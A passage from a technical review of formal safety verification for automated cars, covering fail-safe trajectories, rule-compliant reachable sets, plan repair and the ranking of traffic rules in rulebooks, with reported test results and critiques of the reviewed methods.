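where Free(t) contains the collision-free states at time t, and χ(t′, x, Φ) is the car's state at time t′ if it starts from x and follows the control law Φ. In words, the car is not in a collision now, and some way of driving keeps it out of one for ever.

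Computing the whole set would take too long in moving traffic, so Pek and Althoff compute a smaller set that certainly lies inside it. A state belongs to the smaller set if the ego vehicle keeps at least one of two distances from the vehicle ahead:

- The **safe distance** leaves room to stop. Its formula is the one in R_G1 if the vehicle ahead can brake at least as hard as the ego vehicle.
- The **evasive distance** is enough to swerve into a free lane next to it. Moving sideways by w metres at an acceleration of a takes √(2w/a) seconds, plus the reaction time of the steering. The evasive distance is how far the ego vehicle travels in that time, minus how far the vehicle ahead travels while braking hard.

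Pek's track tests used limits of 4 m/s² for braking and 8 m/s² for lateral acceleration, with 0.3 seconds for each reaction time. With these values, an ego vehicle approaching a stationary car in its lane at 13 m/s needs 25 metres to stop but only 16 metres to move over by one 3.5-metre lane. If the next lane is free, the layer can therefore wait another nine metres before it intervenes. At 5 m/s, however, braking takes less distance than swerving.

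Whether a fail-safe trajectory keeps the car safe indefinitely depends on the law as well as on physics. A car stopped in its lane stays safe only because the drivers behind it have a duty not to hit it. The law also restricts where a car may stop. A fail-safe trajectory that ends in a motorway lane could be legally safe and still break R_I1, the rule against stopping there. Pek found a similar conflict in a simulated emergency where the only way out was onto the shoulder. He recommends letting automated cars use the shoulder in such cases, and notes that legislators would have to change the rules.

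### The proof by induction

The layer guarantees that the car always has a safe plan, however often the planner fails. In every cycle, the memory holds a plan that the car can drive from its present state, that avoids collisions whatever other road users legally do, and that ends in an invariably safe state. Pek proves this by induction, showing that it holds at the start and that if it holds in one cycle, it also holds in the next.

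The car starts in an invariably safe state where it can remain, such as standing still in a safe area. The initial fail-safe trajectory, F₀, is to stay there.

In the first cycle, if the layer cannot verify the intended trajectory, the car keeps to F₀, which is safe by assumption. If the layer can verify the trajectory, the memory holds its safe part followed by a new fail-safe trajectory, F₁. Both avoid all the predicted areas, and F₁ ends in an invariably safe state, so the claim holds.

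**Every later cycle.** Assume that the claim holds in cycle k. In cycle k + 1, there are two possibilities:

- The layer verifies a new intended trajectory. The new plan replaces the old one, and the claim holds for the same reasons as in the first cycle.
- The layer fails to verify one. The car continues with the old plan, which is still valid even though the traffic has moved on, because the prediction behind it already included everything that the others could legally have done since. The plan cannot run out either, because it ends in a state from which the car can stay safe.

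The claim therefore holds in cycle k + 1, and by repetition in every cycle.

When a cycle fails, Pek refers to the fail-safe trajectory from the previous cycle. But if two cycles fail in a row, the previous cycle did not produce one, and the car needs the last one that was successfully computed. Stating the claim in terms of the memory covers this case and matches Pek's algorithm, which adds a plan to the memory only after successful verification.

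Each part of the proof relies on different assumptions:

| Part of the proof | Assumption | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The car has a first fallback | The car starts in an invariably safe state | The induction has no starting point |
| A verified plan avoids collisions | The sensors detect every relevant road user, with errors inside the stated bounds | The check omits someone or puts them in the wrong place |
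| A verified plan avoids collisions | The car follows the plan within the stated bounds | The car leaves the space that the layer checked |
| The old plan remains valid | Other road users stay within the modelled physical limits and traffic rules | Someone can enter the path of the fallback |
| The old plan does not run out | Its final state is invariably safe | The car ends up somewhere it cannot safely stay |
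| A failed cycle does no harm | The memory, controller, brakes and steering work | The car has a safe plan but cannot drive it |

The starting condition is easy to meet in a parked car, but harder to meet when a human driver switches the system on in moving traffic. In the motorway recordings that Maierhofer and colleagues checked, more than a third of the vehicles broke the safe-distance rule. If a driver handed over control while following too closely, the layer might have no first fallback unless there was room to swerve.

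If the layer fails to find a fail-safe trajectory that exists, the car drives the old plan and loses a little time. The proof allows for such failures. In Pek's test on a recorded drive, the solver failed 14 times in 6,157 verification attempts for reasons he could not identify. But if a bug made the layer accept a plan that overlaps a predicted area, no later step would be certain to catch the error. The risk of such a bug is the main reason to use a small, formally checked program.

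### Finding a way out in milliseconds

The proof is useful only if the verification layer usually finishes in time. Althoff and Dolan's program took 4.2 seconds to verify a 7.5-second manoeuvre, but they wanted an answer within about 0.1 seconds in emergencies, such as a child stepping into the street. They planned to keep a database of verified results for a small number of typical emergency manoeuvres.

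Pek and Althoff compute a new fail-safe trajectory each time, using convex optimisation to make this fast. In a convex problem, any weighted average of two permitted solutions is also permitted, and a solver can't get stuck in a local minimum of the cost function that is worse than the global one. Driving around an obstacle is not a convex problem, because passing on the left and passing on the right may both be safe while the average of the two goes through the obstacle. Pek and Althoff therefore choose the kind of manoeuvre first and then split the motion into two convex problems.

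The longitudinal problem determines how far along the road the car is at each moment. Its variables are position, speed, acceleration and jerk. The predicted areas limit how far along the road the car may be at each moment. If braking alone can keep the car within that limit, the program plans to brake. Otherwise, it evaluates a swerve.

The lateral problem then determines how far the car is to the left or right of a reference path, such as the centre of the lane. For small angles, its main equations are

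d′ = v(t) · (θ − θ_path) and θ′ = v(t) · κ,

where d is the sideways offset, θ is the car's heading, θ_path is the direction of the path, κ is the curvature of the car's motion, and the prime marks a rate of change. If the speed v(t) were still open, both equations would multiply unknowns by each other. Since the longitudinal problem has already fixed the speed, the equations are linear and the problem is convex. Three circles stand in for the shape of the car, and each has a left and a right limit at every moment.

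The safe distance depends on the square of the ego vehicle's speed, but the solver accepts only linear constraints. Pek and Althoff replace the curve of safe distance against speed with straight segments that never fall below it, so the car may have to keep slightly more distance than necessary, but never less. More segments fit the curve more closely but take longer to compute.

Because braking and steering share the tyres' grip, splitting the motion requires the program to reserve grip for the swerve before it plans the braking. If the tyres can provide 8 m/s² in total and the swerve needs 4.8 m/s², then √(8² − 4.8²) = 6.4 m/s² is left for braking. The program may still choose a speed profile for which no steering solution exists, although a different profile would have worked. The layer then treats the verification as failed and the car drives the old plan, so the car sometimes makes less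 progress, but the proof still holds. For complicated scenes, Pek adds a step that first computes the area the car can reach without a collision and then selects a corridor through it.

In three of the track tests, verification took 13, 26 and 23 milliseconds on the car's computer, with its processor running at a reduced 1.2 GHz. On recorded city traffic, the prediction averaged 20.1 milliseconds per call and the fail-safe planner averaged 16.1. These times are not directly comparable with Althoff and Dolan's 4.2 seconds, because nearly all of that time was spent computing the ego vehicle's reachable set, including the controller's errors. Pek and Althoff suggest accounting for those errors by enlarging the obstacles or checking the ego vehicle's reachable set, but consider this outside the scope of their paper.

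Computing time also varies with the number of nearby road users. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff address this by first computing a quick, overly cautious answer from coarse models and then refining it for as long as time allows.

### Test drives and recorded traffic

Althoff and Dolan tested their method on a double lane change, in which the car swings out around an obstacle and returns to its lane. A converted Cadillac SRX drove the manoeuvre at 7.5 m/s on a former steel production site in Pittsburgh, 14 times over potholes and loose tarmac and 13 times on a better surface. The obstacle and the other vehicles existed only in software, so that a failure could not cause a real crash. They considered three situations:

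- With an oncoming vehicle 110 to 120 metres away at the start, the program proved the manoeuvre safe.
- With the oncoming vehicle only 85 to 95 metres away, the program could not prove it safe. The car had to keep to its previously verified plan and stop behind the obstacle.
- In the last situation, the vehicle again started 110 to 120 metres away but left its own side of the road after 5.9 seconds. The program stopped assuming that it would keep to its lane and verified a new braking plan, in which the ego vehicle comes to a stop before the other vehicle could reach it.

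The last result shows that legal safety does not rule out every collision, because the other driver could still hit the stationary car. The drives were gentle, with a lateral acceleration of at most 2 m/s².

Pek ran a more demanding set of 127 experiments on 13 and 14 August 2018, using a BMW 7 Series on a closed test site near Munich, at up to 15 m/s and in weather from heavy rain to sunshine. Foam dummies served as a parked car and a pedestrian, and all moving traffic was simulated. For some runs, Pek wrote a deliberately bad planner that aimed for random speeds and weaved from side to side. In one run, this planner accelerated the BMW to about 10 m/s towards the foam car without reacting to it. After seven seconds, the fail-safe trajectory took over and the BMW stopped directly in front of the dummy. In another run, at 13 m/s, the BMW swerved into the next lane instead of stopping.

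The car's response also depended on which lanes it could use. When a simulated vehicle cut in and braked hard, the car made an emergency stop if the shoulder was off limits. It swerved onto the shoulder in a similar run where that was allowed. The hardest swerve in the tests, around a pedestrian, reached a lateral acceleration of 4.8 m/s². Pek and Althoff report that the car remained safe in all 127 experiments.

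For denser traffic, *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* used critical urban scenarios recorded on real roads. Pek's dissertation describes such tests with three planners. One planned around the most likely motion of other road users, another chose from a set of sampled trajectories, and the third ignored other road users completely.

In one scenario, the ego vehicle has to turn left across oncoming traffic and a cycle lane. With the planner that used other road users' most likely motion, the layer could not exclude a collision between 2.4 and 5.4 seconds in, and its fail-safe trajectory stopped the car before the intersection. Once a cyclist had passed, the layer verified the turn, and the car completed it ahead of the oncoming traffic. The planner that ignored other road users accelerated harder towards the intersection, so the fail-safe trajectories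 required braking at up to 6 m/s². The car then waited for less than two seconds and turned safely.

In another scenario, a pedestrian looking at his phone suddenly crosses the road. With the planner that ignored him, the car constantly switched between intended and fail-safe trajectories. The car still avoided him and averaged 6.36 m/s, slightly more than the 6.09 m/s it averaged with the planner that used his most likely motion.

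These runs are the best experimental support for the claim that safety need not depend on the planner, since even a planner with no information about other traffic could not make the car drive an unverified trajectory. But the pedestrian scenario also depended on a decision made outside the proof. The model's rules forbid pedestrians to cross in front of passing vehicles, so the standard prediction would not have included this pedestrian's crossing. Pek removed the rule for him before he stepped into the road, and suggests that a separate prediction module could make such decisions. If the module failed to identify a pedestrian who might break the rule, the verification layer could approve a plan that left no way to avoid him.

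TUM's *The accident preventers*, a press release about the 2020 article, quotes Althoff as saying that the technique prevented accidents in the simulations with no loss of driving performance. The article concludes that the technique could drastically reduce the number of traffic accidents. A few short recorded scenarios show that the method can work in difficult traffic, but they are not enough to estimate how many accidents it would prevent. BMW, which supplied the test car, also helped fund the research.

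All of these tests used simulated or recorded moving traffic around the ego vehicle. Pek also recorded four drives through real commuter traffic, but a human drove the car, and Pek applied the safety layer to the recordings afterwards. His dissertation lists a layer that meets ASIL D, the strictest safety level in ISO 26262, as future work.

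## Searching only among plans that obey the rules, and repairing those that do not

Pek's safety layer guards against collisions, so the other traffic rules need a separate check. A monitor can do this, but it returns only a verdict or a robustness value. If a plan fails, the planner has to produce another without guidance on where to search. *Specification-Compliant Driving Corridors for Motion Planning of Automated Vehicles* (Irani Liu and Althoff, 2023) therefore uses the formalized rules to narrow the search before it begins.

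One of their tests shows when this matters. The ego vehicle drives on a two-lane motorway while another vehicle approaches on a ramp, so R_I5 forbids moving into the right-hand lane. A widely used planner that samples many candidates produced 3,839 drivable, collision-free plans, 58% of which obeyed the rule. Irani Liu and Althoff then also required the ego vehicle to reach a given section of road between 1.0 and 2.4 seconds into the plan. Only 18 plans, or 0.47%, met both requirements, and the time needed to find one rose almost a hundredfold. Checking plans one at a time was the faster method in the version without the added requirement.

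### Computing what the car can still do

The alternative is to compute the ego vehicle's own reachable set, which starts from the car's present state and covers every plan the car could choose. The safety layer also uses such a set, but only around a single plan.

Irani Liu, Würsching and colleagues, in *CommonRoad-Reach*, present an open-source tool for this. It models the car as a point with limited speed and acceleration along and across the road, and advances in short time steps. With the rules included, each step has three parts:

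1. **Propagate.** The program moves the whole set forward by one step, allowing every permitted acceleration.
2. **Remove forbidden states.** It removes positions where the car would hit an obstacle, by repeatedly halving any rectangle of positions that overlaps one.
3. **Split by predicate.** It divides the rest into pieces according to which predicates hold, for example where the gap is safe and where it is not.

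Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 30 m/s, 57 metres behind a car that is forecast to hold 20 m/s. The ego vehicle can brake or accelerate at up to 6 m/s², and R_G1 uses the same braking limits and reaction time as before. After one second, the ego vehicle has covered between 27 and 33 metres and drives at between 24 and 36 m/s. The gap is 50 metres if it has braked throughout, when the rule requires 17, and 44 metres if it has accelerated throughout, when the rule requires 57. The program uses the safe-distance predicate to split the set of reachable states and drops the part in which the gap is too short. After two seconds, the ego vehicle could also be in the next lane, where R_G1 no longer applies to the other car.

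For a rule with a deadline, the program must also track progress, because a car that has not yet reached its target may still do so. It does this by applying model checking to the car's options. It translates the formula into an automaton, a diagram whose states record progress so far, such as "not yet reached" and "reached", and labels each piece of the reachable set with the automaton states possible for that piece. The program drops any piece for which the automaton has no valid next state, since no continuation can satisfy the formula. At the end of the plan, it also drops pieces that are still "not yet reached", then works backwards and removes everything that leads only to dropped pieces.

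Irani Liu and Althoff compute the full reachable set before checking it. Lercher and Althoff (2024), in *Specification-Compliant Reachability Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles Using On-the-Fly Model Checking*, check at every step and split the set only by predicates that are still relevant to the formula. At an intersection where the ego vehicle has to give way, this reduced the number of pieces from 163 to 23 and the computation time from 185 to 12 milliseconds. In two other hand-made scenarios, the time fell from 37 to 11 milliseconds and from 204 to 22.

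### An empty set and a non-empty one

Lercher and Althoff prove that their set contains every drivable trajectory that satisfies the formula, so if the set is empty, no such trajectory exists. Irani Liu and Althoff use this check to reject contradictory or impossible requirements before planning starts.

The proof depends on the forecast and the formula. In these experiments, every other vehicle follows a single predicted path, and a different path might leave room for a legal plan. The set can also be empty when the car is not in danger. If the ego vehicle in the example started 30 metres behind the other car, it would already be breaking R_G1, which requires 35 metres, so no plan could satisfy "always keep a safe distance", even though braking would restore the gap in about half a second.

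If the other car had cut in a second earlier, R_G1 would permit the short gap. But Irani Liu and Althoff's translation of the rules treats anything before the plan's first step as false, so a literal reading leaves out the cut-in and the three seconds of grace it gives the ego vehicle. An empty set then shows that no plan satisfies the translated formula, but R_G1 itself may still allow one. To avoid this, the program would have to carry the recent past over into each new plan.

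A non-empty set does not prove that a compliant plan exists. Over-approximation, which makes a "safe" verdict from the safety layer reliable, here makes only an "impossible" verdict reliable. The point model can brake and swerve at full strength at the same time, which real tyres cannot do. When the program removes collisions, it also replaces the car's outline with the largest circle that fits inside it. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide becomes a disc 1.8 metres across, so the set may include stopping in a space only three metres long. Lercher and Althoff therefore describe the computation as preparation for planning. The planner still has to find a trajectory and check it against the formula.

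### Driving corridors

Obstacles and rules usually break the reachable set into separate areas. A driving corridor is a sequence of connected areas, one for each time step, in which each area is reachable from the one before. Each corridor roughly represents one manoeuvre. In the example, one stays behind the slower car and another moves into the next lane. The planner receives a corridor as limits on position and speed, so the manoeuvre is already chosen when convex optimisation starts.

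The number of possible corridors grows exponentially with the length of the plan. For a scene with six other vehicles on three lanes, Irani Liu and Althoff calculate that an earlier method would have to check about 250 billion paths individually. Model checking covers all the paths in their own graph without listing them, and the computation it needs grows only in proportion to the size of the graph.

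In the difficult version of the on-ramp test, sampling within the best corridor raised the share of compliant plans from 0.47% to 25%. When the planner also rejected every plan that left the corridor, all the remaining plans complied, but they were only 62 of the 1,021 sampled plans that obeyed the rules. A strict corridor can discard many legal plans, which is acceptable if the planner needs only one and the corridor contains a good one.

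The published run times come from different computers and scenarios, so they indicate only the order of magnitude:

| Method | Test | Length of plan | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irani Liu and colleagues, collisions only | 100 CommonRoad scenarios | 3 s | 53 ms on average, or 26 ms with a precomputed graph |
| Irani Liu and Althoff, with predicates | over 50 CommonRoad scenarios | 3 s | 75% within 250 ms |
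| Lercher and Althoff, with rules checked at each step | 125 recorded motorway scenes with entering vehicles | 2.4 s | 75% within 70 ms, maximum 332 ms |

The times for collisions apply only when the tool measures positions along the road. With ordinary map coordinates and wider limits on the car's motion, the averages rose to 378 and 227 milliseconds.

Computation is often faster when the car has fewer options. Irani Liu and Althoff raised the ego vehicle's initial speed in a crowded scene from 4.7 to 14.6 m/s, where a collision was unavoidable, and the computing time fell from 140 to 4 milliseconds. This helps in an emergency, but it doesn't set an upper limit on computing time. Lercher and Althoff's slowest case had three vehicles entering the motorway, and the rule had to take each of them into account.

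Two other methods reduce the computation further. Kochdumper and Bak (2023), in *Real-Time Capable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving Using Reachable Sets*, compute only the motion along the road and treat lane changes as separate events. Lercher and Althoff (2025), in *Efficient Driving Corridor Extraction for Autonomous Vehicles Using Best-First Reachability Analysis*, explore the most promising areas first, so planning can start before the reachable set is complete. *SanDRA* (2025) uses rule-compliant sets to filter a language model's decisions.

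### Repairing a plan

Lin and colleagues let any planner propose a plan and change only the part that has to change. Their program works as follows:

1. A monitor finds the time-to-violation, the first step at which the plan breaks a rule.
2. A solver for yes-or-no formulas chooses which parts of the rule to make true.
3. The program estimates the time-to-comply, the last step from which a manoeuvre such as full braking or steering can still achieve this.
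4. From that step on, it computes the rule-compliant reachable set, selects a corridor and optimises a new trajectory inside it.
5. It checks the result and returns it only if it obeys the rules. If the choice from step 2 proves physically impossible, the solver makes another.

This combination of a logic solver and a physical feasibility check is an example of satisfiability modulo theories. The solver can satisfy R_G1 in four ways: the ego vehicle keeps a safe distance, is not behind the other vehicle, is not in its lane, or is excused by a recent cut-in. It first tries the option that a statistical model trained on recorded traffic estimates is easiest to change. A poor estimate can waste time, but the final check still rejects any illegal plan.

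In the running example, the original plan holds 30 m/s for four seconds. Suppose the solver selects the option of keeping a safe distance. The table shows the actual gap and the gap that R_G1 requires, in metres, for the original plan and two repairs.

| Time | Original plan | Brake at 6 m/s² from 2.0 s, down to 20 m/s | Brake at 2 m/s² from 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 42 (35) | 42 (35) | 42 (35) |
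| 2.0 s | 37 (35) | 37 (35) | 37 (32) |
| 2.5 s | **32 (35)** | 33 (26) | 33 (29) |
| 3.0 s | **27 (35)** | 30 (17) | 29 (26) |
| 3.5 s | **22 (35)** | 29 (9) | 26 (23) |
| 4.0 s | **17 (35)** | 29 (7) | 23 (20) |

With half-second steps, the time-to-violation is 2.5 seconds and the time-to-comply is 2.0. The repair leaves the first two seconds of the plan unchanged.

However, the late repair breaks another rule, R_G2, which forbids braking more than 2 m/s² harder than a vehicle ahead that is still at a safe distance. Even the gentlest braking that works from 2.0 seconds exceeds this limit. To satisfy both rules by braking, the car has to start at 1.5 seconds. Lin and colleagues include only the rules that the original plan breaks in their formula, and R_G2 isn't one of them, so somebody would have to add it for the program to find the earlier, gentler repair.

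The solver's options are also stricter than the rule, because each must hold throughout the plan. A car that keeps its distance for two seconds and then changes lanes obeys R_G1 but doesn't satisfy any one option throughout. Lin and colleagues relax this requirement for the time between the start of the repair and the original violation, but the program can still miss some legal repairs.

### Repair compared with full replanning

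Lin and colleagues tested the program on 150 recorded German traffic scenarios in which a vehicle broke a rule, and treated that vehicle's motion as the plan to repair. They compared the program with two planners that start from scratch. One translates the rules into an optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables (mixed-integer optimisation), and the other samples candidate plans. The success rates below cover all 150 scenarios, but each computing time comes from a single example.

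| Method | Safe distance and speed limits | Stop sign | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 98.5%, 127 ms | 98.9%, 88 ms | 75.0%, 193 ms |
| Mixed-integer replanning | 97.7%, 1,708 ms | 69.7%, 699 ms | 33.3%, 2,401 ms |
| Sampling-based replanning | 98.4%, 1,408 ms | 67.0%, 218 ms | 32.4%, 1,812 ms |

Across all the scenarios, repair took 114 milliseconds on average and less than 200 in over 96% of cases. On motorways, it succeeded about as often as replanning but was faster.

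The large differences at intersections are weaker evidence about replanning in general. The mixed-integer planner accepts only convex regions, so Lin and colleagues had to enlarge the area where two paths cross, which often left no solution. The sampling planner checks comfortable plans first and gets to plans with hard braking late. Better versions of either planner might reduce these differences somewhat.

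The program failed to repair a quarter of the priority violations. In some recordings no legal plan existed from the starting state, while in others the strict options or loose reachable sets may have caused the failure. Lin and colleagues don't report how many failures had each cause, so the share of repairable plans that the program missed is unknown.

Reachable sets account for much of the speed. When Lin and colleagues replaced them with a random tree search, repairs took over 400 milliseconds on average for the first two groups of rules and timed out for the priority rules. Changing the plan only from the last possible moment, the time-to-comply, helped less consistently. For priority violations, replanning from the start took 117 milliseconds on average, compared with 181 when the program first searched for the time-to-comply.

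They also ran the program in a simulator, on top of Kochdumper and Bak's planner, where it corrected violations at a stop line and in a left turn. On a real Volkswagen van whose planner ignored the formalized rules, the program made the van stop at a marked line. The van waited about five seconds instead of the required three because the sensor software slowed the computer down. The van test shows that repair can run in a real car, but not how it handles other traffic on the road.

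When no repair succeeds, Lin and colleagues suggest either a fail-safe trajectory or a plan that breaks the rules as little as possible. The second option requires deciding which rules matter most.

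## Ranking the rules when they cannot all be kept

In the usual example of a conflict between rules, a car has broken down in the ego vehicle's lane, next to a solid line. The ego vehicle can cross the line or stay where it is.

*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a strict planner that looks up the rules for the current scene and removes every manoeuvre that would break them. In a no-passing zone it disables lane changes for overtaking, so it would stay behind a broken-down car for as long as the car blocked the lane.

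The automotive supplier Aptiv considers this the wrong target and argues that automated cars must break certain rules to be safe, as human drivers do. It gives the example, among others, of a double-parked truck that forces a detour across solid lane markings. That example is more about traffic flow than safety, since a car waiting behind a truck is in little danger. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives a better one. On a road with a limit of 65 mph where most people drive at 80, obeying the limit and keeping up with traffic may each increase the risk of an accident.

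Sometimes no legal plan exists. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, attribute this to other road users breaking rules, overly restrictive rules, or wrong assumptions. Exceptions written into the rules can resolve some conflicts, and the motorway formulas already contain some, such as a three-second grace period after a cut-in. But Halder and colleagues consider it often intractable to list every combination in advance.

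### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) introduced a general way to write down a ranking of rules. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed it for the cars of nuTonomy, a company owned by Aptiv.

A rule in a rulebook is a function that gives each possible outcome a number, which is zero if the outcome complies and grows with the violation. Whoever writes the rule therefore has to decide how to measure a violation. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds spent above the limit. A collision rule might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a collision at least slows down. No outcome is ruled out as infeasible, because the car has to do something even when all its options are bad.

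The rulebook also ranks the rules, but the ranking may be partial. One rule can rank above another, two can have equal rank, or their order can be left open. Plan x is at least as good as plan y if, for every rule r that x violates more than y does, some higher-ranked rule r′ favours x:

r(x) > r(y) ⇒ there is an r′ ranked above r with r′(x) < r′(y).

Plan x is better than y if this holds for x against y but not for y against x. Censi and colleagues illustrate the definition with four ways of dealing with an obstacle:

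| Plan | Blocked | Leaves lane | Too close to obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: stop behind it | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b: squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | longer |
| c: pass with more room | 0 | 1 | 0 | longer still |
| d: pass on a wider path | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

Suppose "do not get blocked" ranks highest and "keep the path short" ranks lowest, with lane keeping and clearance in the middle, unordered relative to each other. Plans b, c and d are better than a because they do better on the highest rule. Plan c is better than d, which differs only in being longer. Plans b and c are incomparable because b does worse on clearance, c does worse on lane keeping, and they do equally well on the only rule ranked above those two.

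Censi and colleagues consider an incomplete order of rules useful because a specification can then leave open whatever its author does not care about. The car still has to drive one of the plans, so developers add priorities until the order is complete. On nuTonomy's Renault Zoe test platform, the planner stayed in its lane when lane keeping ranked above clearance, and crossed the lane boundary when the order was reversed.

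In another of their tests, the planner receives false information that two vehicles have appeared 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, while the car is driving at 9.5 m/s and may brake at no more than 3.5 m/s². The car needs almost 13 metres to stop, so it cannot avoid a collision. If all collisions count equally, the planner swerves into the opposite lane, where the car has more distance to brake and hits the vehicle there at a lower speed. If collisions that are the ego vehicle's fault rank higher, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle that is driving on the wrong side. The impact is harder, but the ego vehicle is not at fault.

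Developers can refine a rulebook by ranking two unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank or adding a new rule at the bottom. Censi and colleagues prove that these changes preserve every existing preference between outcomes. A country could therefore issue a basic rulebook, and a manufacturer could extend it without reversing any of those preferences. In 2019, nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen ranked groups.

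### Packing a ranking into one number

If every rule has its own place in the ranking, the better of two plans is the one that does better on the highest-ranked rule where they differ. Planning with such a complete order is called lexicographic, because it compares plans the way alphabetical order compares words.

The standard method optimises the highest rule first, then the next one among the plans that are equally good on the first, and so on. This requires a separate optimisation for every rule. Halder and colleagues need only one, because they turn the violations into a single number:

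1. **Measure.** The cost of a rule is the size of its negative robustness, or zero if the plan satisfies the rule.
2. **Round.** Thresholds divide the cost into a few levels, with level 0 reserved for full compliance.
3. **Pack.** Each rule gets its own group of binary digits, with the highest-ranked rule at the front. The result, read as one binary number, is the plan's score, and the lowest score wins.

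Rounding is necessary because exact comparison lets a negligible difference on a higher-ranked rule outweigh a large difference on a lower-ranked one. Without rounding, a plan with costs of 3.005 and 100 would beat one with costs of 3.006 and 2.

With three rules at four levels each (0 to 3), each level takes two binary digits, so the score weights the rules by 16, 4 and 1, in order of priority. A plan with violations (0, 1, 3) scores 4 + 3 = 7, and a plan with (0, 2, 0) scores 8. The first plan ranks higher because it violates the second rule less. With equal weights, the plans would score 4 and 2, and the second would rank higher. Violations of the lower two rules add at most 15 to the score, so they cannot outweigh one level of the top rule.

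The score is still a weighted sum, but the weights are safe to use because the number of levels is limited. This limited number also means that the last level covers everything beyond the final threshold. If that threshold for speeding is 30 km/h over the limit, the planner treats 40 km/h over the same as 80. Rounding can also reverse the exact order of two plans when they fall into the same level of a higher rule and a lower rule then separates them.

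Halder and colleagues apply this to the broken-down car, using two levels for collisions, seven for progress and four for lane keeping. They rank progress above lane keeping. The last column shows the scores with those two rules swapped.

| Plan | Collision | Progress | Lane | Score, progress first | Score, lane first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | **5** | 9 |
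| Pass without returning | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 25 |
| Stay in the lane behind the car | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 | **5** |
| Hit the car | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 | 36 |

The method therefore does not settle whether the ego vehicle should cross the line. It carries out whichever order somebody has chosen.

Ordinary robustness scores "always stay in the lane" by the worst moment, so it would not distinguish the two ways of passing if both go equally far over the line. Halder and colleagues therefore add a term for how long the violation lasts. In a simulated intersection, a measure based only on duration made the car drive off the road and not come back.

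### How well the planner works

The planner starts with random variations of steering and acceleration, scores the resulting trajectories and concentrates its next samples around the better ones. After 20 rounds it returns the best trajectory it has found, which may not be the best possible because it tries only finitely many samples. On 10,000 small test problems with known solutions, the scores were on average 0.26% above the optimum, compared with 4.13% for an earlier version of the solver.

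For CommonRoad, Halder and colleagues ranked twelve rules. Physical limits, collision avoidance and making way for an ambulance rank highest, and comfort and keeping to a schedule rank lowest. In their most detailed scenario, the ego vehicle plans to turn left at a busy intersection while an ambulance approaches from behind. The ego vehicle moves out of its lane to let the ambulance pass, returns, brakes hard when an impatient driver cuts in, and then follows that driver.

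They also compared their method with rule-by-rule optimisation on 1,750 scenarios. Their planner took 0.38 seconds on average, and the rule-by-rule version took 4.9 seconds. The rule-by-rule version found no solution in 51.3% of the scenarios, and in the rest the two produced plans of almost the same quality. The failure rate is weak evidence about rule-by-rule optimisation in general, because this version used the same random sampling and discarded every sample that did worse on an earlier rule. Compared with five other solvers using the same number of samples, their planner scored equally well or better in 74% to 93% of the scenarios.

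The planner is still slow for driving. In the intersection scenario, the car follows each three-second plan for only 0.2 seconds before replanning, but computing a plan takes almost twice that long on a workstation processor. Real-world tests are left for future work.

The twelve-rule ranking also conflicts with the paper's opening example. Staying in the lane ranks sixth, above not holding up traffic (tenth) and keeping to the schedule (twelfth). The rule about holding up traffic makes an exception for a car stuck behind a slow vehicle. Taken literally, this ranking would keep the ego vehicle behind the broken-down car.

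### When several futures are possible

Halder and colleagues predict that every other road user will continue at constant velocity, but an approaching driver may yield or keep going, and a plan that ranks best in one case may rank badly in the other. The field calls this multimodal uncertainty. In June 2026, Bouzid, Qi and colleagues combined it with ranked rules in *Autonomous Driving with Priority-Ordered STL Specifications under Multimodal Uncertainty*. Their planner also samples many trajectories and scores each one partly on how well it satisfies the rules. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control with Signal Temporal Logic*, object that such planners, including that of Halder and colleagues, have no direct link to a formal condition that would ensure compliance. Their own planner is based on such a condition but approximates it to run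 in real time, so it does not guarantee compliance either.

Wongpiromsarn extends rulebooks to uncertain futures by giving each rule a risk measure and a tolerated level of risk. In the example, a car drives at 15 m/s towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. Slowing down makes some of them more likely to cross, because they think the car is yielding. The probabilities are illustrative, and the severity of a collision is the square of the impact speed.

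| Plan | Chance of collision | Average severity | Worst severity | Other violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 0.225 | 225 | none |
| Slow down gently | 1% | 1.75 | 175 | slows traffic slightly |
| Brake to a stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | holds up traffic, uncomfortable |
| Keep going, move over by 1 m | 0 | 0 | 0 | leaves the lane |

Avoiding collisions ranks first, then lane keeping, then traffic flow and comfort. Any of four plans can be best under this ranking, depending on how risk is measured and how much is acceptable. Keeping going is best if a 0.1% chance of a collision is acceptable. If the limit is stricter, the choice between stopping and moving over depends on whether a deviation of one metre is acceptable. Slowing down gently is best if only the worst case counts and a collision severity of 175 is acceptable but 225 is not.

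### Who decides the order?

Censi and colleagues think that, after an informed public debate, national and global regulation should include the rules and rankings that concern safety and liability, rather than leaving these most important priorities to engineers. They think manufacturers could choose the rest. Aptiv's article instead describes developers encoding the ranking and adapting it from country to country.

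Developers can also ask people how they want cars to drive. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark with ranked groups of rules, includes an algorithm that swaps priorities until the ranking agrees as closely as possible with human judgements of example trajectories. But Wongpiromsarn cites preference data showing that people disagree about the best way to drive, so the result depends on whom the developers ask. People may also prefer a choice that the law forbids.

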